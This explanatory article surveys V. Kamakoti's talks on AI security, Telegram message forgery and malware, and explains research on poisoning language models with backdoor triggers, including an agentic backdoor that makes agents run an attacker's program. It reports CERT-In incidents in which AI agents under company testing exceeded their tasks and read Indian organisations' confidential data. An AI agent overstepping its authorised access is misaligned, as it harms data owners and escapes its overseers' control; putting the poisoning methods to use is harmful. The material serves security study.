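# V. Kamakoti's public talks on AI security, deepfakes and AI-enabled cyber threats

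## Who V. Kamakoti is and what record exists of his talks

Veezhinathan Kamakoti (born 1968), usually "V. Kamakoti" in the press, is an Indian computer scientist and the director of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public engineering university in Chennai. He designs processors and studies how to make computer systems secure. Since 2022 he has also spoken publicly about who is accountable for the mistakes of artificial intelligence, how attackers could tamper with it or use it, and how forged digital material deceives people. Most of these remarks are short interview answers, panel comments or quotations in press releases, and some were recorded much more reliably than others.

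### His research and his posts

Kamakoti's field is hardware. *Kamakoti Veezhinathan*, a staff profile from the IIT Madras data science centre RBCDSAI, lists his areas as secure systems engineering, high performance computing, VLSI design and computer architecture. VLSI (very-large-scale integration) means putting very large numbers of transistors on one chip. Computer architecture is the design of a processor's instructions and of the parts that carry them out. *Veezhinathan Kamakoti*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, adds cryptography and the security of cyber-physical systems, which are physical equipment under software control, such as a power grid or a pacemaker.

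He is best known for Shakti. According to CeRAI's *V. Kamakoti*, his profile at the institute's Centre for Responsible AI, he led the team that designed this processor, the first that India developed for itself. Shakti suits mobile devices and networking equipment, and it could reduce India's reliance on imported chips in communications and defence. Kamakoti has also said that he took up the work because India needed hardware to build AI models at home, according to Outlook's *Shakti-man of India* (2024).

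His listed research areas do not include machine learning. The CeRAI profile calls him an expert in artificial intelligence, and he headed an AI task force for India's commerce ministry, but that was a policy job. His research gives him authority on compromised chips and network defence, but less on questions such as how many false examples it takes to corrupt a language model. A specialist in training such models would be a more reliable source on those.

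Kamakoti became director of IIT Madras at the start of 2022 and still held the post on 30 July 2026. That day the news agency IANS reported, in Prokerala's *IIT Head Kamakoti's contributions should not be questioned* (2026), that senior academics had defended him against a remark by the opposition politician Priyanka Gandhi Vadra. One of them mentioned the "other eminent members" of the central government's committee on examination reform, which implies that Kamakoti sits on it. He also chairs the Centre for Responsible AI and led the creation of CyStar, the institute's cybersecurity centre, whose subjects include AI security.

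His other advisory post is on the National Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that advises India's National Security Council. BioSpectrum's *Today the biggest challenge in super computing is coming from biology* (2022) uses that name, while the name appears as "National Security Advisory Council" in the CeRAI and MIT Sloan profiles. None of the three gives the dates of his term. The seat is evidence that the government wants his advice on security, but it does not make his conference remarks government policy.

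### Why a chip designer asks who controls each layer

A computer works in layers. The processor carries out instructions. The operating system runs on the processor and controls which parts of memory each program can read, and applications run on top of the operating system. An AI model is also an application, made up of a large file of numbers and the code that does arithmetic with them. Every layer depends on the ones below it. If a chip's maker hides a circuit that copies passwords out of memory, an antivirus program is very unlikely to find it, because the program runs on that chip and can work only with what the chip returns.

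In August 2022, two medical-device scientists interviewed Kamakoti for BioSpectrum and asked about the security of implants. He answered that every active implant has a microprocessor at its core, so a fault there affects everything the implant does. He then distinguished accidents from sabotage, saying "we can afford to have bugs but we cannot have a malicious microprocessor."

He offered two remedies in that interview and called each "the only solution". The first was for makers to publish their software's source code and their hardware's design for anyone to examine, as happens with the Linux operating system. He said firms could still earn money by customising the result, as Red Hat and SUSE do. The second was *Aatmanirbhar Bharat*, "self-reliant India", the government's slogan for domestic production. He said India must make its own chips and write its own code, and that if somebody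 tells you the depth of the Ganges, you should tie a stone to your own thread and measure it.

These are different remedies. An Indian company could keep its chip's design secret, and a foreign team could publish every detail of one. The Ganges comparison supports inspection rather than domestic manufacture, since people can measure a river they did not dig. Domestic manufacture does provide some assurance that the factory built only what the design specifies, which inspecting the design cannot provide. Attackers exploit accidental flaws as readily as planted ones, so bugs are tolerable only if somebody finds and fixes them in time, a condition Kamakoti did not state and one that is harder to meet in silicon than in software.

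### The AI pipeline and three kinds of danger

AI adds more points at which to ask who is in control. The AI pipeline is the series of steps that produce and run a model: collecting data, training, testing, deployment and use. For example, staff at a college that wants to filter fraudulent email might collect 10,000 old messages and label each one "genuine" or "fraud". In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's outputs mostly match those labels. The staff then test the model on another 1,000 labelled messages not used in training and, if it does well, install it on the mail server.

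From then on the college is doing inference, which means running the trained model to get an answer. When a new message arrives, the model computes a fraud score, say 0.93, and the server holds back any message that scores above 0.5. In a simple system like this one, the model's internal numbers stay fixed during inference, so a mistake that entered during training affects every later message until somebody retrains the model.

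An attack on an AI system interferes with some step of this pipeline. An outsider might slip a few hundred fraudulent messages labeled "genuine" into the training data, or word a message so that the trained model scores it below 0.5. In an attack made with AI, the attacker uses their own model to write thousands of convincing fraudulent emails or to produce malicious software, and needs no access to the college's model. IIT Hyderabad's *Securing the Frontier* (2026), the abstract of a talk by the computer scientist Sandeep K. Shukla, also separates the use of AI by attackers and defenders from the security problems of AI-based systems.

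A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has made or altered with AI to deceive people into taking it for a recording of a real person or event. The college's accountant might get a voice message in which the director appears to approve a payment. Even experts can be fooled. Shaastra, an IIT Madras magazine, describes a doctoral student named Kundu who had built a model to improve deepfake detection. He spent a whole day wondering how a childhood friend had met the footballer Lionel Messi before he realised that the photograph was AI-generated.

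One attack can combine all of this, and a forgery can also involve no AI. For example, someone can use a chat app's ordinary edit feature to change an old message, then present it as proof of what people knew last week. These threats need different defences, because vetting training data doesn't protect against a cloned voice and a deepfake detector can't detect an edited text message.

### What he said, from 2022 to 2026

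In his first interviews as director, Kamakoti discussed AI as a matter of ethics. In *Teaching rural children, organic farming and ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Hindu on 21 January 2022, he argued for "value education" as technology comes closer to people's lives. His example, in the full text that IIT Madras reposted, was Aarogya Setu, the Indian government's contact-tracing app for Covid-19. He called the app a marvel, but wanted a balance between privacy and security, and an education in values for the people who build and use such technology.

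He was more specific a few weeks later in an Indian Express interview, which IIT Madras reposted as *Responsible AI, hyper-automation, integrating humanities with tech top priority* (2022). He asked, "If something goes wrong with respect to AI, who is responsible?" and how anyone could ensure that an AI system is accountable and free of bias. He said these matters would determine whether AI succeeds, and promised to make responsible AI a major focus of the institute.

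In both interviews, Kamakoti worries about a system that fails or discriminates with nobody to answer for it, and he does not mention an attacker. He does discuss one in the BioSpectrum interview that August, but the target is a chip. So in 2022 he was already talking about irresponsible AI and sabotaged computers, but had not yet combined them into the idea of a sabotaged AI model.

Only some of his reported remarks over the next three years concern the subject. Outlook's October 2024 profile is mainly about semiconductors, and Electronics For You's *Veezhinathan Kamakoti’s Life Journey* is a biographical interview. He spoke directly about security at the launch of CyStar. In an IIT Madras release, he said that attackers now target critical infrastructure sector by sector, and not only for money. He called for "proactive cyber defence mechanisms" but did not mention AI in the quoted remarks.

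In October 2025, the Centre for Responsible AI held a conclave on AI governance in Chennai before the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting in New Delhi the following February. Dinamalar's *IIT Madras' Wadhwani School of Data Science & AI advances responsible AI governance* (2025) covered the conclave on 7 October. Kamakoti wondered there how anyone could certify a chatbot for schools. According to a release from IIT Madras, he asked whether a "Censor board" should decide which material may go into such a chatbot. His stated reason was that he wanted children to learn Indian pedagogy and an Indian point of view. He raised the board as an interesting question and did not propose a design for it.

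Kamakoti was present when the centre's next conclave, on "Safe and Trusted AI", opened on 10 December 2025 (IIT Madras, 2025). DT Next's *IIT-M conclave charts Global South’s roadmap for safe and trusted AI* (2025) reported that he stressed the urgency of safety frameworks as AI enters healthcare, education and decision-making. This is a reporter's summary of his speech, and it does not specify which frameworks he meant or what they should guard against.

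Kamakoti's two most important appearances were in 2026. On 20 February he sat on a panel at the summit and spoke about poisoned training data, AI models under India's control, and malware that changes its form. Digital Watch's *HETEROGENEOUS COMPUTE FOR DEMOCRATIZING ACCESS TO AI* (2026) provides a transcript. In June, during a dispute over alleged leaks of the question paper for NEET, India's entrance examination for medical colleges, he demonstrated how someone can alter a Telegram message. Press reports on 16 June, including Mishra's *NTA, IIT Madras explain Telegram curbs ahead of NEET re-exam* (2026), covered the case.

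| Date | Occasion | Subject | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2022 | Interview with The Hindu | Ethics, privacy and security | Newspaper article with quotations |
| Early 2022 | Interview with the Indian Express | Accountability and bias in AI | Newspaper article, in a repost by IIT Madras |
| 23 August 2022 | Interview with BioSpectrum | Malicious chips, open designs | Questions and answers, in excerpts |
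| 11 October 2024 | Profile in Outlook | Shakti, dependence on imports | Magazine article |
| October 2025 | Conclave on AI Governance, Chennai | Certifying chatbots for education | Press release from IIT Madras with a quotation |
| 10–11 December 2025 | Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI, IIT Madras | Urgency of AI safety frameworks | Summary in DT Next |
| 20 February 2026 | Panel, India AI Impact Summit | Data poisoning, sovereign models, malware, trust | Transcript from Digital Watch |
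| June 2026 | Telegram demonstration | Altered messages as false evidence | Press reports, among them Mishra |
| No date given | Launch of CyStar, IIT Madras | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Press release from IIT Madras with a quotation |

Digital Watch's transcript is a rough record of what Kamakoti said. It repeats one of the moderator's sentences many times, gives Kamakoti's name once as "Kamothi", and appears to have him call himself the director of "one of the premium students in the country". These errors suggest that software produced the text and nobody corrected it. Digital Watch also prints a summary above the transcript, but its language is much smoother than his, so its phrases can't safely be quoted as his words.

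In the June coverage, Free Press Journal's *NTA And IIT Madras Justify Telegram Ban Ahead Of Re-NEET* (2026) and the article that Mishra edited both carry copy from the Press Trust of India, a news agency, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Work that belongs to his colleagues

CeRAI, the centre that Kamakoti chairs, has a web page titled *Advisory Activities* that lists a series of government posts held by Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the institute's school of data science and AI. Ravindran's work is easily mistaken for Kamakoti's. Ravindran chaired the subcommittee that the information technology ministry set up in November 2023 to develop guidelines for AI governance. He also sat on the ministry's committee on deepfakes, which a court had told to review petitioners' proposals and study other countries' laws.

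The task forces are the most likely source of confusion between Kamakoti and Ravindran, because each man led one. Kamakoti's, for the commerce ministry, dealt with AI in general. The other dealt with cybersecurity and AI for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, and RBCDSAI names Ravindran as its chairman. The name "Shakti" can also cause confusion, because Kamakoti's processor shares it with a fact-checking collective that looked for deepfakes during India's 2024 election. Ravindran's list also includes a seat on the collective's advisory council.

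The warning about deepfakes at the December 2025 conclave came from Mohammad Y. Safirulla, director of the government's IndiaAI Mission, not from Kamakoti. Ravichandran (2025) reported for ETV Bharat that Safirulla said people who misuse deepfake technology would face legal action under existing Indian law.

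## Poisoned training data, secrecy and the call for sovereign models

Kamakoti's fullest recorded remarks on attacks against AI systems last about three and a half minutes. He made them on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, on a panel about spreading AI computation across phones, local servers and data centres. The moderator, Kazim Rizvi, asked how this mix of hardware could help protect critical infrastructure and public systems. Kamakoti mostly talked instead about who may learn what a model has taken in, who can tamper with it, and what "trust" means.

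Kamakoti also spoke earlier in the session, before Digital Watch's recording begins. Arun Shetty of Cisco mentions that Kamakoti had asked what Cisco was doing about networking. Shetty later credits him with a point about keeping users secure, but in the transcript Gokul Subramaniam of Intel makes that point.

### The argument in the order he made it

Kamakoti started from need-to-know, the security rule that people may see only the information their task requires. He took the phrase from the British sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister*. Suppose a hospital trains a model on all its records, including psychiatric notes. A billing clerk who has no right to open those notes may be able to learn their contents by asking the model. Kamakoti framed the problem as whether the person asking needs to know. He said that this was where cybersecurity came in, and immediately concluded that "we have need to have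 sovereign models."

A sovereign model is an AI model built and run under a country's own control. Kamakoti brought up sabotage only after calling for such models. Shetty had just warned that someone can inject toxicity into a model, and Kamakoti agreed, saying that "we can go poison the whole thing" and make it tell people what it should not, or need not. He may have meant both secrecy and poisoning as reasons for sovereign models, but the "that's why" in his answer refers to secrecy.

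He also worried about a case where he does some inferencing and "my training data set goes for a toss", an Indian English idiom for falling apart. Running a model doesn't normally change its training data. The remark makes sense for a system that is later trained on its users' conversations, because an attacker could poison it by talking to it. Or he may have meant, loosely, that the damage from bad training data appears when the model is run.

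Kamakoti then said that models for education should work along similar lines to the censor board for movies (the transcript has "since our board", almost certainly a mishearing), so that "certain details alone should be fed into it". He called a model a *bachcha*, a child, which repeats whatever you teach it and then generates a little more. In October 2025 he had only wondered aloud about a board for school chatbots, but by February he was saying that people should build models this way.

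Kamakoti's points apply to different stages of the AI pipeline, though he did not arrange them by stage or use the terms "pipeline" and "data poisoning". A board would act when developers collect data, poisoned data affects the model during training, and the need-to-know principle matters once people use the model. He did not discuss testing, when a buyer might hope to catch a poisoned model before relying on it.

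### What the session summaries added

Digital Watch has published two versions of its page on the session, and the summaries in both state Kamakoti's position more strongly than he did. According to one, he insists that sovereign models are essential to prevent adversarial attacks and data poisoning. According to the other, he argues that critical infrastructure and public systems require them. In the transcript, critical infrastructure comes up only in Rizvi's question, and Kamakoti never says that a sovereign model would prevent poisoning. That technical claim is much harder to defend than a general call for national control.

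The same version credits him with suggesting models that answer according to each user's level of authorisation, similar to security clearances. This is a reasonable design, but he had only asked a question. The version also compares his idea for education to film ratings, which limit who may watch a film, whereas Kamakoti wanted to limit what goes into the model. It changes the subject of the *Yes, Prime Minister* joke from need-to-know to trust. Digital Watch states in a disclaimer that this material is generated by its software and is not an official record.

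### How planted text changes a model

Data poisoning means putting false or harmful examples into training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker slips 200 fraudulent messages into the training data of the college's email filter. Each is labelled "genuine" and contains the odd phrase "blue heron invoice". The phrase sets these messages apart from other fraud, so the filter learns to lower the fraud score whenever it appears. The attacker can then get a fraudulent message through by including the phrase. The filter still passes the college's test because the test messages don't contain it.

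Security researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor and call the phrase that activates it a trigger. Language models can acquire backdoors from unlabelled text. They learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, so if a trigger always precedes a certain kind of text in the planted documents, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the trigger.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that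 training adjusts). They trained some models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models' training data contained far more clean text. They also trained some models of the two smallest sizes on half as many tokens and others on twice as many.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To test this, they compared the perplexity of the output, roughly how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

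The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 600 times as much. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. When they trained a model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

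Kamakoti, however, feared a model that tells people the wrong things, which is more serious than one that produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first and largest round of training, survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German in response to a trigger.

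A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up that gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, testing a much more harmful behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. Each agent had 32 tries at each prompt. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The smallest model did so on 13.1% of prompts with the file path, so in this experiment the bigger models were easier to corrupt.

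The most effective poison was plain prose that stated the rule as if it were technical documentation, which gives a filter little to detect. The poisoning didn't show up in ability tests either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Poisoning 0.1% of that training set takes 100 million tokens, but some attacks on the largest model still worked at 0.0005%, or about half a million tokens, which is close to the total in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

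*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It describes a backdoor planted in fine-tuning, where poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) made the attack work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, then disabled the backdoor. When Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, their attack's success rate barely moved, from 92.0% to 91.3%. This may be because training a model to refuse harmful requests directly affects a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but hardly affects one that concerns file paths. Developers therefore can't count on later training to remove a backdoor.

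### What national control would protect

An Indian laboratory that trains on the open web uses many of the same pages as an American one. An attacker can plant text on those pages without entering either laboratory's data centre. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, a smaller collection of Indian-language text is no safer for being small, although there is less of it to check.

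National control has some value here. The developer of a model can record where each document came from, exclude doubtful sources and retrain after finding poison. A customer who rents a closed foreign model can do none of this. Control also removes the risk that a foreign supplier will plant a backdoor on purpose. Domestic insiders could still plant one, including the contractors who often write fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues mention these contractors as a possible route for poisoning.

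It does even less to enforce need-to-know access. Moving the hospital's model from a server in Virginia to one in Chennai changes which companies and governments can reach it, but the billing clerk can still ask it about psychiatric notes. A model's parameters mix what it learned from all the records, so the hospital can't lock each patient's information separately inside the model. The hospital would do better to keep confidential records out of training and store them in a database, with software that checks the user's permissions before passing any record to the model. It could also train separate models for groups with different access rights.

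Either method works under Indian or foreign ownership, though a foreign host might see the records as they pass through. Need-to-know therefore requires access controls against insiders and control of the hosting against outsiders. Kamakoti's "that's why" applies only to the hosting. Access controls will matter more if enterprises and governments build models with their own superior data, as Shetty urged on the same panel.

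### Better reasons for sovereignty, and its limits

The computer scientist Sandeep Shukla made a broader case in Outlook Business' *India’s reliance on foreign LLMs poses serious national security risks*, where he listed three dangers. The United States could restrict exports of the advanced chips that India needs for training. A supplier or its government could lock Indian users out, as happened to a company that he said lost Microsoft services through sanctions connected with Russian oil. A foreign open-source model could also contain a malicious component, inserted by accident or on a government's instructions, though he gave no example of such a model. He wants India to reach full technological sovereignty, ideally within a decade.

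Shukla overstates the risk when he names Llama and DeepSeek among the models that India could lose. Their makers publish the parameters, so a copy that an Indian company has already downloaded keeps running whatever the maker decides. Lockout is mainly a danger with models that run on the supplier's servers. A company that downloads an open foreign model largely avoids lockout, but the model could still be contaminated.

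On 12 June 2026, events supported his point about access when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, in a directive aimed at foreign nationals. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that India is Anthropic's second-largest market. She also described proposals there for a fund of ₹500 billion a year and calls to embrace open-source and Chinese models, which would replace one foreign dependence with another. Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the Indian government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure.

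US officials then assured India that access to technology, once provided, would not be cut off, the country's information technology secretary, S. Krishnan, told Seth (2026) in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to an account in Lawfare that October. An assurance is weaker than owning the model, and the argument has continued. In November Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian developer Sarvam AI, warned against dependence on foreign models in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He has a commercial interest in the matter because Sarvam builds Indian models.

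The June shutdown is strong evidence that a foreign government can cut off access to a model. That risk is the best argument for sovereign models, but Kamakoti does not mention it in his recorded remarks. The dangers he raised were poisoning and need-to-know, and the shutdown provides no evidence about either.

Maya Sherman, an AI policy researcher and formerly Israel's innovation attaché in India, doubts that any country can be fully sovereign in AI. In Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026), she says that no nation yet runs all of its AI independently, and that nations instead manage their dependencies. Data centres need land and water that local people may refuse to give up, and even Meta has had to limit its employees' use of AI to save money. She expects groups of countries to specialise and share.

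Shukla's statement that India has not started making high-end AI chips fits her view. An Indian model trained on American chips is safe from a sudden shutdown by a foreign AI company, but its developer may be unable to train the next one. Sherman's approach also suggests asking which dependence could hurt India soonest and what it would cost to replace, which is more useful than asking whether a model is sovereign. Kamakoti did not rank the dependencies, but cost has at least come up at his institute. In November 2026 he released *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a paper from its Centre for Responsible AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026).

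### A censor board for training data

Kamakoti's proposal for education is his most direct answer to poisoning, because it controls the training data. If a school's model trains only on textbooks that a board has read, an attacker can't poison it by planting a web page and has to get a poisoned text past the board or alter one after approval.

A film censor can watch a film in two or three hours, but training data takes far longer to read. Even Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, trained on about 12 billion tokens (20 per parameter), or roughly 9 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 300 years to read them. A board could read a few thousand textbooks, but a model trained on those alone would probably write poorly and answer few questions.

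Developers usually work around this by starting with a model trained on a large amount of general text and fine-tuning it on the approved books. That reintroduces text from the open web, along with any backdoor that survives the fine-tuning. A board could more realistically approve sources instead of individual pages, and use software to search the rest for suspicious patterns. It would also have to test the finished model because, as in Kamakoti's comparison with a child, the model repeats what it was taught and then adds something the board hasn't approved.

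### Is trust a mathematical relation?

Kamakoti ended with an argument about trust that he said he always repeats. To define A, he said, you need some B that is equivalent to A. An equivalence relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. For trust, this would mean that everyone trusts themselves, that y trusts x whenever x trusts y, and that x trusts z whenever x trusts y and y trusts z. Kamakoti said that trust has none of these properties, and that it also changes with the subject and the time of day.

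He is right about the properties, and one counterexample disproves each. Suppose Asha runs a hospital's computers, Ravi installs its AI software, and Meena supplies the scans used to train the model.

- Asha makes a colleague check her own changes because she knows she makes mistakes, so trust is not reflexive.
- Asha trusts Ravi to install software, but Ravi would not trust Asha to do it, so trust is not symmetric.
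- Ravi trusts Meena's scans, but Asha has never seen how Meena collects them and does not trust them, so trust is not transitive.

Meena's case is the one relevant to poisoning. If the hospital accepts her scans only because it trusts Ravi and Ravi trusts her, anyone who corrupts her data also affects the hospital's model.

Trust can be easy to define even if it is not an equivalence relation. Kamakoti confuses two uses of "equivalent". A definition has to be equivalent to the term it defines, but the relation it describes need not be an equivalence relation. "Is a parent of" is not reflexive, symmetric or transitive, yet it is easy to define. Trust is difficult to define because it depends on context and time, as he also points out. For example, Asha trusts Ravi to install updates but not to read patient files, and she stops trusting his account on the day someone steals his password. The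 relation therefore needs at least four entries, T(x, y, c, t), meaning that x trusts y with task c at time t.

Much of the mathematics that Kamakoti said "we have to build" already exists. Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis treated trust as a number that depends on the situation, with a threshold above which one party cooperates with another. Need-to-know requires something close to the "trust management" that Matt Blaze, Joan Feigenbaum and Jack Lacy proposed in 1996, in which a program checks signed credentials against a written policy before it allows an action.

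Audun Jøsang's subjective logic also includes a measure of ignorance. After r good experiences and s bad ones, a person's belief is r/(r+s+2), disbelief is s/(r+s+2), and the remaining 2/(r+s+2) is uncertainty. If Ravi has chosen suppliers well eight times and never badly, Asha's belief in his judgement is 8/10, or 0.8. If Meena has made 18 good deliveries to Ravi and no bad ones, his belief in her is 18/20, or 0.9. In a common version of the rule for chains, Asha's belief in Meena is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the other 0.28 is uncertainty. Trust weakens at each link, and it passes along the chain only because Asha's 0.8 is about Ravi's choice of suppliers, not his skill at installing software.

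This kind of arithmetic fails against a backdoor. All 18 of Meena's deliveries could be poisoned and Ravi would still count them as good, because the model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger. To help against poisoning, a mathematics of trust would have to count evidence of where the data came from and who could have changed them, as well as the model's behaviour so far.

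## AI-driven cyberattacks, deepfakes and forged digital evidence

On the February 2026 panel, Kamakoti discussed network defence after poisoned models. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he told Cisco's Arun Shetty that the company inspects traffic "with some signatures", but that now "the malware can change its signature". He called this the biggest challenge. He did not say that AI makes the changes, but the session was about AI, and he next discussed the new kind of inference that defenders would need.

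### How malware gets past a list of signatures

Data crosses a network in packets, each with a header, which holds the addresses, and a payload, which holds a piece of the content. A simple firewall reads only the header. Deep packet inspection also reads the payload and compares it with a list of malware signatures, which are patterns of bytes or behaviour that identify malicious software. If analysts find that a password-stealing program always contains the same run of 20 bytes, they add that run to the list, and every device with the updated list can block the program.

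This is fast and seldom blocks harmless traffic, but it detects only malware that somebody has already caught. An attacker can rewrite the program with different bytes, or encrypt most of it with a new key for each victim. Either change removes the 20-byte run, but the program still steals passwords.

The technique is much older than today's AI. In 1990, Mark Washburn wrote 1260, usually considered the first virus to vary its own code in this way. A code-writing model makes this variation easier because it can restructure the program for every target, which used to take a skilled person's time.

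Deep packet inspection has another weakness that Kamakoti did not mention. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a device in the middle of the network can't read the payload unless the organisation decrypts it there. Software on the receiving computer can inspect a program after decryption and monitor what it does. For example, a document viewer that suddenly starts encrypting a thousand files is suspicious even if its code looks harmless.

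### Why he wants mixed hardware

Kamakoti concluded that defenders "have to bring some more different architecture", and that it would be heterogeneous. Heterogeneous computing combines different kinds of processors, or devices, local servers and data centres, so that each task runs on suitable hardware. He gave no reason, but the likely one is speed.

A link that carries 100 gigabits a second in packets of 1,000 bytes handles 12.5 million packets a second, which leaves 80 nanoseconds for each. Specialised chips can compare bytes with a list in that time. A small neural network with a million parameters needs about two million arithmetic operations per packet, or 25 trillion a second, which is heavy for a general-purpose processor but ordinary for an AI accelerator. A sensible design would run the byte comparison on every packet, a small model on whatever looks odd, and a large model in a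 data centre on the few cases that remain.

So mixed hardware can make this kind of detection practical, but accuracy depends on the model and its training data. According to Digital Watch's summary, Kamakoti argued that heterogeneous systems are needed for "rapid malware-signature updates". In the transcript, however, he says that the malware changes its signature, and he doesn't mention updating the list of signatures faster.

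He returned to the subject at the end of his answer, saying that heterogeneous systems would have their own security problems and that "edge connectivity server all the three people have to work together" on them. The transcript is garbled, but the three are clearly the makers of devices, networks and servers, and Qualcomm, Cisco and Intel were all on the panel.

A good argument for this cooperation, which Kamakoti did not make, is that phones, networks and servers each provide different evidence, and any one piece might have an innocent explanation on its own. A phone can record which app opened a connection. Network traffic can show that 40 phones contacted the same unfamiliar address within a minute, and a server's logs can show that one of their owners has just logged in from two cities.

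### What attackers exploited in India

On 15 October 2026, eight months after his remark, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyber incidents, issued a warning it rated critical. The warning, published in CERT-In's *Advisories*, can be used to test his remark. It describes incidents in which the attacker was an AI agent, meaning software that can plan work, issue commands and act on the internet for long periods on its own.

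Some of these agents belonged to AI companies that were evaluating them online. The agents went beyond their assigned tasks, entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal and confidential data. None of the organisations noticed, and CERT-In learned of these cases because the AI companies reviewed their own records and reported them.

Criminals ran the other agents to make money from Indian targets, using publicly available AI-based hacking tools. The tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims who fixed only some of their problems suffered a larger attack within days.

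CERT-In nevertheless called the weaknesses behind all these incidents "conventional". The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) lists them: passwords and keys left in public code, forgotten test interfaces still reachable from the internet, cloud accounts with far too many permissions, and unpatched software. CERT-In told organisations to search their code for exposed keys and replace them, shut down old interfaces, and give each account only the access it needs.

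A changing signature doesn't matter much in such a case, because an agent that logs in with a valid key may use no malware. Its request for a customer's file can look exactly like one from the company's own software, so deep packet inspection would find nothing to match, however fast the chip. A server might detect that an account which normally reads 30 files an hour has just read 20,000, but replacing the exposed key earlier would have kept the agent out.

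Kamakoti's wider point, that a fixed list of known threats is no longer enough, holds up better. According to The Hacker News, CERT-In published no indicators of compromise for either kind of incident, such as file fingerprints or the addresses of attackers' servers, which other organisations could have added to their lists. Fast attacks also strengthen the case for automatic detection, because a four-hour attack could end before a team that reads its logs every morning notices it.

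The warnings to the financial sector are similar. On 9 October CERT-In described thieves who stole the credentials that lenders' and payment firms' programs use to connect to each other, then ordered transfers directly into accounts they controlled. The Hacker News reported that AI tools may have helped them. Access control is the first defence against stolen credentials, too. On 5 November Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam newspaper, covered a critical CERT-In warning about AI-assisted attacks by a group called CRAFTY FALCON on banks, other lenders and fintech companies, a threat the agency considered active and growing.

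For an Indian lender, the first priority seems to be securing exposed keys, since even a weak attacker can use one. Faster detection seems to come next, because patching and access control protect only against known flaws. Kamakoti's case for better detection is strongest for attacks that exploit new ones.

### A PDF sent at 3:39 PM

The forgery that Kamakoti demonstrated in June 2026 needed far less skill. It arose from the dispute over the NEET medical entrance exam. Officials had cancelled the 3 May exam over allegations that question papers had leaked, and more than two million candidates had to sit it again on 21 June, as The Record reported. The government ordered Telegram to restrict access across India until after the new exam and to disable message editing until the end of the month.

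On 16 June the National Testing Agency (NTA), which runs NEET, posted a video of Kamakoti defending the technical part of its case. NDTV (2026) quotes him as saying that a person can send a Telegram message at 3 PM and edit it the next day or later "without changing the timestamp". Anyone who sees it afterwards will think the new content was there from the start. He knew of at least two earlier attempts to cause panic in this way, concerning JEE Advanced (the IIT entrance examination) and the aptitude test for the IISERs, a group of public science institutes.

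He also demonstrated this with a PDF sent on Telegram at 3:39 PM. A minute later, a different PDF had replaced it in the same message, which still showed 3:39 PM. OrissaPost, which carried the Press Trust of India's report, added that "nothing indicates that anything changed."

Kamakoti deliberately withheld the exact method and called this responsible disclosure, according to The Tribune's *IIT Madras Director warns against fake ‘paper leak’ claims* and Business Today's *IIT Madras Director Exposes How Fake 'Paper Leak' Videos Can Be Created* (2026). The term normally means that a researcher privately tells a product's maker about a flaw and allows time for a fix before publishing. Neither article says whether Kamakoti had told Telegram. There was also little left to withhold, because he and the NTA had both publicly named message editing as the cause.

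He advised candidates to disbelieve such claims and prepare for the examination. He also warned the public not to treat Telegram messages as foolproof evidence, which is more useful advice. The Tribune's article also recommends checking claims through official channels, which would not satisfy a candidate who suspected the officials themselves. That recommendation appears to be the reporter's own.

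### What the reports checked

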